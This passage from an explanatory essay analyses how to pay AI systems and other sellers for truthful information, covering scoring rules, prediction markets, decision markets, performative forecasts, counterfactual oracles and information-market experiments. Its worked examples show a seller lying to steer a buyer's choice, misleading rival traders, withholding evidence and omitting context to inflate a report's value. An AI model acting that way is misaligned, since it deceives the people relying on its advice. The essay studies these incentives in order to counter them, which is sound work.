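The retailer can raise the stake without paying more on average if it also deducts a fixed amount from the payment. The deduction is the same for every report, so it doesn't change the incentives. Suppose the stake is $25,000 and the deduction is $18,000. A seller that reads the logs expects $3,000, or $1,000 after costs, while one that doesn't read them expects $750. But a seller that reports 80% now earns $6,000 if the migration succeeds and owes $9,000 if it fails. The retailer needs a deposit or some other assurance that the seller will pay. If it can't get one, it has to reduce the deduction and pay more on average. This problem doesn't arise in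 training, where a negative reward costs nobody any money.

Sellers are hardest to motivate when the answer looks obvious beforehand. If 99% of migrations succeed, a seller that reports 99% without investigating has an expected error of only 0.0099. Perfect information could reduce the error by no more than that, so the stake would have to exceed $200,000 to justify the same $2,000 of work. The quadratic rule therefore pays little for finding rare disasters, which are often what a buyer most wants to hear about.

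A training reward also determines which questions a model gains most from improving on. Under right-or-wrong grading, raising the chance of a right answer by ten percentage points always adds 0.1 to the expected reward. Under RLCR, it adds 0.17 if the chance rises from 80% to 90%, but only 0.03 if it rises from 10% to 20%. This may partly explain why RLCR sometimes lowers accuracy, although none of these experiments tested it.

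### Prediction markets

With several sellers, the buyer could pay each of them by a scoring rule, but it would then pay repeatedly for the same information. A prediction market avoids this by paying traders for improving on the current estimate. The economist Robin Hanson showed how to build one from a scoring rule. The market displays a probability, and anyone may change it. A trader who moves it from q to r receives

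B × (ln r − ln q) if the event happens, and B × (ln(1 − r) − ln(1 − q)) if it doesn't

where B sets the size of the stakes. This is the logarithmic market scoring rule. The trader receives the score of the new estimate and pays the score of the old one. Nothing the trader does can change q, so a trader who makes only one trade does best to move the estimate to its real belief.

Suppose B is $10,000 and the estimate starts at 50%. One trader moves it to 70%, and a second moves it to 80%. If the event happens, they earn $3,365 and $1,335. If it doesn't, they lose $5,108 and $4,055. Each trader's payment cancels part of the previous one, so the buyer's total bill depends only on the first and last estimates. In a market that starts at 50%, the bill can never exceed B × ln 2, or $6,931, however many people trade.

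In practice, traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if the event happens, or $1 if it doesn't. When x shares of the first kind and y of the second are outstanding, an automated market maker charges for each trade by the change in

C = B × ln(e^(x/B) + e^(y/B))

To move the estimate from 50% to 70%, the first trader buys 8,473 shares for $5,108. If the event happens, the shares pay $8,473, for the same profit of $3,365. The market maker takes the other side of the trade because uninformed people would be foolish to bet against someone who knows more. It accepts any trade at its current price, and its expected losses are what the buyer pays for the information.

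Trading more than once can spoil the incentive. Suppose the migration will succeed only if both the supplier's platform and the retailer's own data are sound, and each is sound with probability 50%. One AI system has examined the platform and another the data. The market starts at 25%, with B still at $10,000. The first system earns $2,158 on average if it trades honestly straight away, but $3,466 if it waits for the other to trade and then trades using both findings. When both systems can wait, the estimate may stay uninformative until just before the market closes.

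The first system can also mislead the second. Suppose it knows the migration will fail because the platform is unsound, but raises the estimate to 50% as if the platform were sound. The second system believes this signal and moves the estimate to 99% if the data are sound, or to 1% if they are not. The first system then bets on failure. It loses $4,055 on its first trade but gains about $19,000 on average over the whole sequence, mostly at the other system's expense. A trader that expects such tricks will trust price movements less, so the market will pool information less well.

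A seller earns more by waiting here because neither piece of information is worth much without the other. If the two systems had drawn separate samples from the same logs, each pointing to the correct answer 80% of the time, the first to trade would earn $1,927 on average and the second $1,265, so each would want to go first. A buyer can remove the incentive to wait or to rush by letting each seller trade only once, in an order the buyer chooses. The buyer must also stop sellers from returning under other names.

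Economists have long praised markets for pooling scattered knowledge. Bergemann and Ottaviani write that closer theoretical and empirical study is now giving a more nuanced picture.

### Late, missing and disputed outcomes

Delay weakens the seller's incentive to research an answer before it weakens the incentive to report it truthfully. Suppose the seller discounts future money by 10% a year and the outcome will be known in ten years. A $25,000 stake is then worth about $9,600 today. Reporting the true belief still earns more than any other report, but reading the logs now earns about $870 in today's money, less than half of what it costs. To make reading them worthwhile, the stake would have to be more than twice as large, and the seller would have to trust that the buyer will still be around to pay. A developer who needs rewards during training can't wait ten years, which favours mathematics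 problems and quiz questions with an answer key.

Some outcomes never become known, for example because a gloomy report keeps the retailer from moving. When an outcome stays unknown only because checking is expensive, the buyer can check a random tenth of the answers and multiply the stake by ten. A seller that cares about its average payment then has the same incentives as if every answer were checked, as long as it can't guess which ones will be.

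Questions of opinion are harder because, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note, scoring rules can price information where there is a ground truth, but people have to judge it where there isn't. A buyer could still score the seller against a judge's verdict, but the seller would then do best by predicting the verdict. The same problem affects factual questions when the grader makes mistakes. Language models that grade mathematics sometimes accept long wrong answers, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. If a grader accepts every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones, a model that is 70% sure of its answer earns the most by stating 76% confidence.

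## When the answer changes the decision, or the seller cares about it

A proper scoring rule rewards the truth only if the seller's report has no effect on the event that determines its score. Advice often does affect that event, because the buyer acts on it. The rule also requires that the seller gain nothing from the buyer's decision, which is untrue of a seller that takes the supplier's $500.

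### When the buyer sees only the outcome of its choice

Suppose the retailer's current system is about to shut down, so it must move to platform A or platform B. A success still gains it $4 million and a failure still costs it $6 million. The seller believes that A has a 60% chance of success and B a 5% chance. The retailer will choose the platform with the higher reported chance of success and pay the seller for its forecast about that platform, using the quadratic rule with a stake of $10,000.

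If the seller is honest, the retailer chooses A. The expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the seller earns $7,600 on average. If the seller reports 4% for A and 5% for B, the retailer chooses B. The expected squared error falls to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the seller earns $9,525 on average. The lie gains the seller $1,925 and costs the retailer $5.5 million on average. The retailer is unlikely to discover it, because the forecast for B was truthful and nobody will learn how A would have done.

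The seller profits here because failure on B is easier to predict than success on A. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an extreme case in *Decision Scoring Rules*. If the best option is equally likely to lead to any of several outcomes, and another option is certain to turn out badly, a seller paid by the quadratic rule will always recommend the bad option.

A seller who is paid for correcting other people's predictions may also want the buyer to choose an option that those people are wrong about. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which run one prediction market for each option and cancel the bets on options that the buyer doesn't take. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company that uses such a market to choose between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind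 a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader reports this truthfully, the company invests in wind and the trader earns nothing, because the trader corrected only the solar estimate and the bets on solar are cancelled. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the trader expects to gain 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar estimate.

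Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a buyer consults one seller and always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the buyer ends up with the option it would prefer if it knew the truth. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves a broader result that also covers buyers who choose partly at random. Random choice can help only if the buyer also changes the scores.

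### Choosing at random and reweighting the scores

The buyer can divide each score by the probability with which it chose the option:

payment = score / probability of choosing that option

The seller expects the same total as if the buyer had tried every option, so it no longer gains anything by influencing the choice. Similarly, checking a random tenth of the answers at ten times the stake gives the same expected total as checking them all.

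Suppose the retailer takes the platform with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other platform 5% of the time. With reweighting, an honest seller has an expected loss of 0.24 + 0.0475 = 0.2875. A seller that reports 4% for A has an expected loss of 0.56² + 0.24 + 0.0475, or about 0.60, so it no longer gains by lying.

To get honest answers this way, the retailer loses an average of $275,000 by choosing platform B 5% of the time. Choosing B only 1% of the time reduces the loss to $55,000, but the retailer must then multiply the scores for B by 100. If the seller forecasts a 5% chance that B will succeed, and B is chosen and does succeed, the seller owes about $900,000. The buyer can't avoid the problem by ruling out the worst options, because Chen and colleagues prove that every option must have some chance of being chosen for truth-telling to be the seller's single best strategy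 whatever its forecast.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, notes that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random, and may not know the exact probability that they will choose each option. In training, very small probabilities would require enormous amounts of data.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested the method on simulated agents that each held part of the relevant information and learned from their scores. The agents soon learned to report accurately when the market chose options randomly and reweighted the scores. They learned to manipulate the market when it always took the option with the best forecast, although its decisions were often still surprisingly good.

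Boeken and colleagues propose removing the reward for predictability. Under the quadratic rule, this means refunding b(1 − b), the part of the expected loss that comes from uncertainty. A retailer that moves hundreds of shops one by one under the same forecast can estimate that part from the results. The seller then gains nothing by steering the retailer towards a predictable platform, but it also loses nothing if its forecast for that platform is truthful, so even a small bribe could persuade it to steer.

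### Giving the seller a share of the gain

A buyer that wants to take the best option every time can give the seller a stake in the result. If the seller receives 0.1% of the retailer's gains and bears 0.1% of its losses, the seller expects to break even on A and lose $5,500 on B, so it recommends A. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from degenerate cases, any payment rule that gives a single seller an incentive to recommend honestly amounts to giving or selling the seller shares in the buyer's project.

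Selling the shares at rising prices also lets the retailer learn how good the seller thinks the project is. Suppose each share pays $10 if the migration succeeds and nothing if it fails. The first share costs a tenth of a cent, the second two-tenths, and so on. If the seller recommends A, it values each share at $6, so it buys 6,000 for about $18,000 and expects a profit of about $18,000. If it recommended B, each share would be worth only 50 cents to it, and it would buy 500 for an expected profit of about $125. It therefore does best to recommend A, and the retailer can infer from the 6,000 shares it buys that it puts the chance of success at 60%.

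The shares reveal this chance only because there are two possible outcomes. In general they reveal the average gain the seller expects, and Oesterheld and Conitzer show that no such rule can strictly reward the truth about anything else in the forecast. If the retailer also paid for an accurate estimate of the chance of losing customer records, the seller would again have a reason to favour platforms where that chance is easy to predict.

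Boeken and colleagues show that a buyer can avoid this limit if it knows the minimum difference in value between its options. With the 0.1% share, the seller loses $5,500 by recommending B instead of A. An accuracy bonus of at most $5,000 can't make up for that loss, so the retailer can safely add one and learn the seller's full forecast for the platform the retailer chooses.

The buyer has to put a value on every outcome, which is easier for a retailer counting its profits than for someone seeking advice about a medical treatment or public policy. Hudson adds that the method can fail if an outcome changes the buyer's values or its ability to report the outcome honestly. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, a buyer with several sellers must also stop them from betting against the project, because otherwise they could profit when it goes badly.

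### Setting sellers against each other

In Hudson's remedy, the buyer asks two or more sellers about every option and pays each one its own score minus the average score of the others. An option whose outcome is easy to predict raises all the scores alike, so no seller gains by steering the buyer towards it. The buyer doesn't have to value outcomes or choose at random.

Suppose two sellers both know the true chances for A and B, and the retailer uses the more favourable report on each platform. If both are honest, their scores cancel and each keeps only a fixed fee. If one reports 4% for A, the retailer still chooses A because the other reports 60%, and the liar loses 0.56² × $10,000, or $3,136, to its rival. If both report 4%, either can win $3,136 by switching to the truth, so a joint lie is not an equilibrium.

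Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all sellers and outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this result. A developer therefore has to deliberately build the incentive into the reward. The proof assumes all the sellers know the same true probabilities, which fits copies of one model better than rival firms with different data. If their evidence differs, following the most favourable report may often mean following the most mistaken one. And because the sellers' scores always sum to zero, a lie they agree on doesn't lower their combined score. A supplier that pays them both can sustain the lie unless one of them abandons it.

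Hudson trained models in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, in a setting that rewarded influence over the choice of action. Under ordinary scoring, the models became very accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the buyer's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the buyer's results kept improving, even when Hudson added random differences between the competing predictions. Zero-sum training with these differences also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, faster than training in which the forecasts had no effect on the choice.

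### Forecasts that move the event

A forecast can influence an event even when the buyer isn't choosing between options. Researchers call such forecasts performative. Suppose that managers respond to a gloomy forecast by cutting staff, so that if the seller reports a chance of failure q, the actual chance becomes 0.1 + 0.4q. Under the quadratic rule, the seller's expected loss is

(0.1 + 0.4q)(1 − q)² + (0.9 − 0.4q)q² = 0.1 + 0.2q + 0.2q²

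| Reported chance of failure | Resulting chance of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.100 |
| 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.139 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.250 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.500 |

The only truthful report is 1/6, because it is the only one the seller would still believe after making it. But the seller does better by reporting that failure is impossible, which makes failure rarer and therefore easier to predict. This lie helps the retailer. But if the actual chance of failure were 0.5 + 0.4q, the seller would do best by reporting that failure is certain, which would raise the chance of failure to 90%, compared with 83% under the truthful report. The seller pushes the event towards whichever extreme is easier to reach, regardless of what the buyer wants.

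Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this problem is typical. Under mild assumptions about how the event responds, the best-paid report almost never matches what the seller believes after making it, unless that report lies at an extreme. The size of the error depends on how much influence the report has. With two outcomes and the quadratic rule, a best-paid report that isn't at 0% or 100% satisfies

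reported chance − actual chance = s × (reported chance − 1/2)

where s is the change in the actual chance per unit change in the report. If s is 0.1 and the seller reports 80%, the actual chance is 77%. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly generated responses, Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors above 5–10% were common.

For questions with two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the seller's influence can make the errors as small as desired with a specially shaped scoring rule. But the stakes then vary enormously across the probability scale. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the errors arbitrarily small for every form of influence within a given limit. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan,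 2022) instead adds audits to a two-outcome model and constructs a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation.

Sometimes no truthful report exists. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing if they expect many Covid infections, which keeps infections low, and do nothing if they expect few, which lets infections rise, so any forecast of the number of infections will be wrong. The forecaster can still truthfully report what would happen with and without distancing, provided the forecast affects infections only through the policy. But the policymakers will see the outcome of only the policy they choose, so they need one of the remedies for decisions.

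There may also be several truthful reports. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank whose depositors react to forecasts of a run, so forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance would each be accurate. A rule that rewards only honesty doesn't determine which of these the seller will choose, although the choice matters a great deal to the bank and its customers.

A training method can avoid rewarding a model for influencing the event by treating the event as fixed each time it adjusts the forecast. In the retailer's case, if the model starts with a forecast of 50%, failures occur 30% of the time. The forecast then moves to 30%, failures occur 22% of the time, and the forecast gradually settles at 16.7%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such methods lead to truthful forecasts under suitable conditions, as do prediction markets in which each trader has little influence. When several forecasts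 would be truthful, the starting point can determine which one the model reaches.

This should partly reassure a developer who trains a model only on past events. Hudson argues that a model might still learn to choose forecasts by searching for the highest expected score, or might start to influence events after deployment because of how its training generalises. Competition between models could also favour those whose forecasts make the world more predictable, even if training never rewarded them for it.

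### Scoring only answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose removing the seller's influence by hiding the answers that are rewarded, a design called the counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the event and rewards the AI using a proper scoring rule. The rest of the time, people read the answer but the AI gets no reward. Because the answer affects its reward only when nobody can react to it, the AI does best to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer.

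Such a prediction can be wrong once people read it. If managers who see no report treat the migration as they would after a report of 0%, the oracle reports a 10% chance of failure, and the chance rises to 14% when the managers read this. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies whose profits rose with the forecast. Its error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. A prediction that becomes wrong once it is read can be useful as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. It also describes a variant in which the answer is hidden only in the model that the AI uses for planning.

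The design works only for questions that a machine can settle while the AI's answer stays hidden from people. If a hospital asks whether a treatment will work, it has to try the treatment in the cases where it doesn't see the answer. When the first oracle's answer is hidden, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first could then be predicting a world in which people have read the second one's answer. The AI also must not be able to tamper with the automatic grader. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal is to let the AI choose only from a short list of answers that its users consider safe. This limits the harm an answer can do, but people's reactions to a forecast on the list can still make it come true.

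### When the seller gains from the decision

Suppose the retailer asks how likely the supplier is to still be in business in a year, and it will learn the outcome whether or not it moves to that supplier. It will move if the seller reports a chance of at least 60%, and the supplier will pay the seller $500 if it does. Under the quadratic rule with stake S, a seller that believes the chance is b but reports 60% loses S × (0.6 − b)² on average compared with reporting b. If b is below 60%, the seller will lie when this loss is less than $500. With a $10,000 stake, it will lie if b is between about 38% and 60%. A $1 million stake narrows this range to between about 58% and 60%, but no stake eliminates it, because a seller whose belief is just under 60% loses almost nothing by reporting 60%.

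The retailer can instead cancel the interest by paying the seller $500 whenever the retailer stays put. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for sellers with such interests. As Chen and colleagues explain, these rules compensate the seller when the buyer makes a decision the seller likes less. The seller then doesn't care about the decision, so any strictly proper score is enough to make it tell the truth. But the retailer has to know how much the supplier is offering, and the seller has a reason to exaggerate the amount. If the seller can also influence its own grade, Della Penna's condition requires the reward for truth to cover what the seller could gain that way as well as the outside interest.

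### What can advice convey without payment or proof?

A buyer that can't score the seller's report can still learn something from it if their interests are similar enough. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much the buyer can learn. Economists call this setting cheap talk, because the seller's messages don't directly affect either side's payoff and nobody can verify them.

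Suppose the retailer must decide what share of its orders to put through the new platform. The best share for the retailer, x, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Only the seller knows x, and it wants the retailer to choose x + 0.1, perhaps because it earns a little from every order on the platform. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the chosen share and the share it wants.

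The seller can't credibly report x itself. If the retailer believed its reports, the seller would add 0.1 to each, and if the retailer subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the seller would add 0.2. But the seller can credibly say whether x is below or above 0.3. The retailer then chooses the average of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below 0.3" and 0.65 for "above 0.3". When x is exactly 0.3, the seller wants the retailer to choose 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. It prefers 0.15 when x is lower and 0.65 when x is higher, so it does best by telling the truth.

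No finer report is credible. For the seller to be indifferent at each boundary, each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4. Two ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 satisfy this. Three ranges would have to be at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8 wide, which adds up to 1.2, more than the whole scale. With a bias of 0.01, up to seven ranges are possible, but with a bias of 0.25 or more, the seller can convey nothing.

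The coarse message still reduces the retailer's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. But there is always another equilibrium in which the retailer ignores the seller, so the seller has no reason to say anything meaningful.

### Evidence that the seller can withhold but not fake

A seller with documents can prove some of its claims. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that a buyer can then learn everything, even from a seller that always wants to look as good as possible. Suppose a platform has a certified test score, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the seller can show it or stay silent. If the retailer assumed an average score of 50 whenever the seller was silent, every seller with a higher score would show it. Silence would then mean a score below 50, or 25 on average, so sellers with scores above 25 would show theirs too. The same reasoning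 repeats until only a seller with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by showing it, so the retailer can treat silence as a score of 0.

This argument assumes that the retailer knows the score exists, that showing it costs nothing, and that the retailer knows which way the seller would like to mislead it. If the seller might have no score to show, silence becomes a good excuse, as Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the platform was never tested. A seller hides its score if it is below the retailer's estimate after silence, c. On a scale from 0 to 1, this estimate averages the untested platforms, which are worth 0.5, and the hidden scores, which are worth c/2:

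c = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × c × c/2) / (0.5 + 0.5c)

The solution is c = √2 − 1, or about 0.41, so the seller hides every score below 41. Even if the retailer is 90% sure that a test took place, the seller hides scores below 24.

A buyer that asks an AI system for "anything relevant" in the supplier's logs can't tell whether the system left something out, because it doesn't know what the system found. It learns more by asking for the results of the supplier's last ten migrations. If the system reports only nine, the buyer knows that one is missing and can assume that it went badly.

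### Committing in advance to what to reveal

In cheap talk and in disclosure, the seller decides what to say after it has seen the evidence. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), instead consider a seller that commits beforehand to a rule for what it will reveal, which the buyer knows. A firm might commit this way by publishing its system's instructions, if buyers could check that the system follows them.

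Take the retailer's original choice between moving and staying put, in which good news (80%) and bad news (20%) are equally likely and a move breaks even at 60%. The supplier pays the seller for every move. If the seller always recommended moving, the retailer would ignore it. Instead, the seller commits to recommending a move after all good news and after half of the bad news. A recommendation to move then implies a chance of success of

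(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2) / 0.75 = 60%

This is just enough for the retailer to accept, and it moves 75% of the time, compared with 50% if the seller revealed everything. The seller has kept to its announced rule, and the retailer has drawn the right conclusion from every message. Yet the retailer gets none of the $1 million that full information would have been worth to it, because its gains after good news exactly cancel its losses after bad news.

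How much the seller chooses to reveal depends on how its payment varies with the buyer's belief. If the payment curves upwards everywhere, the seller earns more on average when the buyer's belief moves towards either extreme, so it does best to reveal everything. If the payment curves downwards everywhere, the seller does best to reveal nothing. A designer could therefore try to get full disclosure by paying the seller more the further the buyer's final belief lies from 50%. But this works only if the seller is bound by its announced rule, because a seller that is free to lie would earn the most by making the buyer certain of either answer, true or false.

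## Letting the buyer inspect before paying

A buyer that will never learn the outcome may still be able to judge an answer by reading it. It could then pay according to how much the answer improves its decision. But once it has read the answer, it no longer needs to pay for it.

### The inspection paradox

A buyer can't judge a piece of information without seeing it, but once they have seen it, they have little reason to pay for it. Kenneth Arrow described this problem in a 1962 essay on how economies pay for invention, and economists call it the buyer's inspection paradox. The problem doesn't arise with most other goods, because a buyer can inspect them and hand them back, as a shopper does after trying on a coat.

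If the seller insists on being paid first, a retailer that expects one report in ten to be worth $1 million and the rest to be worth nothing will pay at most $100,000 for a report. Sellers whose careful work costs more than that leave the market, which makes the average report worse and lowers the price further. If the seller shows its report first, a retailer that reads good news can move to the new platform and gain $2 million on average without paying. The retailer can promise to pay for useful reports, but that promise is easy to break because it can claim it already knew what the report said.

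Buyers and sellers have partial remedies. According to the fieldwork in *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), buyers of datasets rely on the selling institution's reputation and ask for samples before signing a contract. Sellers can use patents and non-disclosure agreements, but Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall* that a patent publishes the idea, so competitors can design around it, and that non-disclosure agreements are expensive to monitor and enforce.

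Cryptography can sometimes establish what information is worth without revealing it. *SecDVA* (2026) describes how a buyer and a seller of training data can jointly compute how much the data would improve the buyer's model, while each keeps its own data private. This works because a test score defines the value of the data. A seller can also prove that it has a solution to certain formal problems without revealing it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that researchers are still trying to extend such proofs to informal questions, which include most requests for advice.

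### A buyer that forgets

Unlike a manager, a language model can effectively forget a report it has read. The text it reads during a session stays in its context, a temporary store, and reading it doesn't change the model itself. If an operator deletes the context, the model retains none of that text.

Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) used this property to build the Information Bazaar, a simulated market in which language models trade information for their clients. They described it in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* and presented it at a conference that year under the title *Redesigning Information Markets in the Era of Language Models* (Weiss, Rahaman and colleagues, 2024).

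1. The client gives a question and a budget to a buyer agent, a language model that acts for the client.
2. The buyer agent posts a request. Vendor agents search the documents they have the right to sell and reply with a limited number of priced offers. Each offer contains the whole passage for sale, not just its title.
3. A ranking program picks the three most relevant passages. The buyer agent reads them, compares their prices and decides which of them to buy, if any.
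4. The buyer agent pays for the passages it accepts, and the market deletes the others from its memory.
5. The agent drafts an answer and may post follow-up questions. It stops when it has no more questions, runs out of money or reaches a preset limit, and then writes a final answer from the passages it has bought.

The client sees only what the buyer agent paid for. Vendors can therefore show buyer agents their goods in full, provided that the market controls these agents and deletes whatever they decline to buy.

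### How well did the agents shop?

Rahaman and colleagues filled the market with passages from 725 research papers about language models. Prices depended on how often other researchers had cited the first author. A language model wrote a question for each passage, and the researchers kept the 110 best questions. The passage each question came from was its "gold" passage, the one known to contain an answer. The buyers were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, which date from 2022 and 2023, so their mistakes are weak evidence of how well current models would shop.

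In one experiment, for 30 questions, each model chose among the gold passage and two others. The other passages cost $10 each, and the price of the gold passage ranged from $0 to $80. The table shows how purchases changed, apparently in percentage points, when the models could read the passages instead of only the titles.

| Buyer | Bought the gold passage alone | Bought the gold passage, alone or with others | Bought only an alternative | Bought nothing |
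|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +17.2 | +18.6 | −14.8 | −6.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | +4.8 | +8.6 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | +18.3 | +5.3 | −6.7 | +3.6 |

Inspection helped all three models. GPT-4 found the right passage more often, and Llama 2 mostly stopped buying unnecessary passages along with it. As the right passage became more expensive, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 sensibly switched to alternatives. Llama 2 preferred mid-priced passages and avoided the cheapest, perhaps because it treated a low price as a sign of poor quality.

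The models also made wasteful purchases. When Rahaman and colleagues offered them two paraphrases of the same passage at the same price, GPT-3.5 often bought both. When one paraphrase cost more, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 made more mistakes, including paying extra for the same content. They did better when the prompt told them to write out an argument between one character who wanted the best information and another who wanted to save money. The order of the offers also affected their choices. Llama 2 favoured the last of three passages, while GPT-3.5 tended to reject the first.

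To test whether better purchases led to better answers, the researchers gave Llama 2 budgets of $10 to $200 in a market where the average passage cost about $10. Its answers improved as the budget grew. For the same spending, they were better when the model could inspect the passages, and without inspection they stopped improving at about $50. Two features of the design weaken this result. Without inspection, the agents also lost the program that ranked passages by their content, so the benefit may not come entirely from the model's own judgement. GPT-4 also judged the answers, using a reference answer that could have come from GPT-4. In a sample of 50 verdicts, though, GPT-4 agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other.

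The vendors in these experiments sold genuine passages at fixed prices, so they couldn't invent findings, leave out awkward ones or raise prices when demand was high. The experiments are evidence that language models choose better when they can read before they buy, but they don't test whether sellers who are paid this way tell the truth.

### Will the seller believe that the buyer forgets?

A seller will show its information only if it trusts the promise to delete it, and a buyer that runs its own agent could secretly keep a copy. One remedy is to run the agent in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The environment can also issue an attestation, a cryptographic proof of which program it is running, so the seller can check that the program deletes whatever the buyer declines.

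Stephenson and colleagues proposed such a scheme for selling inventions in *NDAI Agreements* (2025). AI agents for the inventor and the investor negotiate inside the protected environment. The two sides receive the contract if the agents reach a deal, and otherwise the program deletes everything. In their model, the inventor does best by disclosing fully, and the scheme tolerates some mistakes by the agents because budget caps and minimum acceptable prices limit the damage. Schlegel and Sun study the same idea as a game in which a player can take a pill to forget chosen events. The pill makes trade possible because the seller sees the buyer take it. Schlegel and Sun caution that attackers have extracted secrets from protected environments by observing side effects such as timing and patterns of memory use.

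Even if the hardware works, the seller's agent has to treat it as secure. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten models to act for inventors and answer an investor's questions about ten inventions. Another model scored how much each reply disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The environment was not actually protected, and the researchers varied only what they told the agents about it.

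| What the seller's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not protected | 0.30 |
| The environment is protected | 0.45 |
| It is protected, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| It is protected, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

A failed attestation made every model disclose less, as it should. A successful attestation hardly changed average disclosure, because the models reacted in opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its disclosure from 0.24 to 0.64, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered its disclosure from 0.57 to 0.16. The models also disclosed more in response to an unsupported claim, which a dishonest buyer could exploit. According to the theory, a rational seller should disclose everything in a protected environment, but these agents on average revealed less than half of what they could. If a market depends on agents showing complete offers, they would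 have to be trained or instructed to do so.

### What information is worth once the buyer has seen it

A buyer that can inspect an offer will pay up to its *ex-post value of information*, its estimate, after seeing the item, of how much the item improved its decision. Let i be the content of the item and p its price, and let U(x) be the buyer's gain from choosing x. If x₀ is what the buyer would have chosen without the item and x₁ is its best choice after reading it, then

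ex-post value = E[ U(x₁) | i ] − E[ U(x₀) | i ] − p

Both averages use the buyer's belief after reading. If the retailer reads convincing good news, it expects to gain $2 million by moving and nothing by staying, so the news is worth $2 million before subtracting the price. If it reads bad news, it stays, as it would have anyway, so the news is worth nothing. The average of the two values is $1 million, which is what the report was worth before anyone opened it.

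If the retailer pays 1% of the ex-post value, the seller earns $20,000 for good news and nothing for bad. That is $10,000 on average, more than enough to cover the $2,000 cost of reading the logs. But if the managers can't detect a lie, a seller that finds bad news stands to gain, and loses nothing, by reporting good news. Inspection lets a buyer see what a message contains, but the buyer has to judge whether the message is true from what it already knows or can find out.

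Ex-post value is never negative before the price is subtracted, because x₁ is by definition the best choice given the buyer's new belief. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use this to prove that a buyer who updates its beliefs by the rules of probability expects to gain from free inspection. Their proof replaces one by Rahaman and colleagues, which wrongly assumed that reading a passage never makes it less desirable. In practice, much of the benefit of inspection comes from finding out that a passage isn't worth buying.

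The same property makes ex-post value a poor test of whether a message was helpful. Any message that changes the buyer's choice looks useful to a buyer who believes it, even if one more fact would show that the change was a mistake.

### When leaving out context pays

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh illustrate this with a forecasting problem in which the seller can't lie but can leave things out. The buyer has to state the probability of an event, and a logarithmic score determines its gain. The buyer's initial estimate is 10%. A first piece of information, I₁, raises it to 40%, and a second, I₂, then lowers it to 20%. For example, the event could be the supplier's bankruptcy within a year. I₁ might be that the supplier missed a loan payment, and I₂ that the bank had agreed to the delay.

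The seller knows both facts. If it reveals only the missed payment, the retailer estimates the value of this information as

0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.311

The first term is the improvement in the score if the supplier fails, and the second is the loss if it survives. If the seller reveals both facts, the value is

0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.044

The seller therefore earns seven times as much by keeping quiet about the bank. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh instead compare gains of ln 4 and ln 2 (1.39 and 0.69), but the buyer receives those only if the event happens. The figures above are averages over both outcomes, as their definition of ex-post value requires.

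Given everything the seller knows, the true chance of bankruptcy is 20%. The missed payment on its own is then worth

0.2 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.047

The retailer pays the most for a message that contains only true statements but leaves the retailer worse off than no message would.

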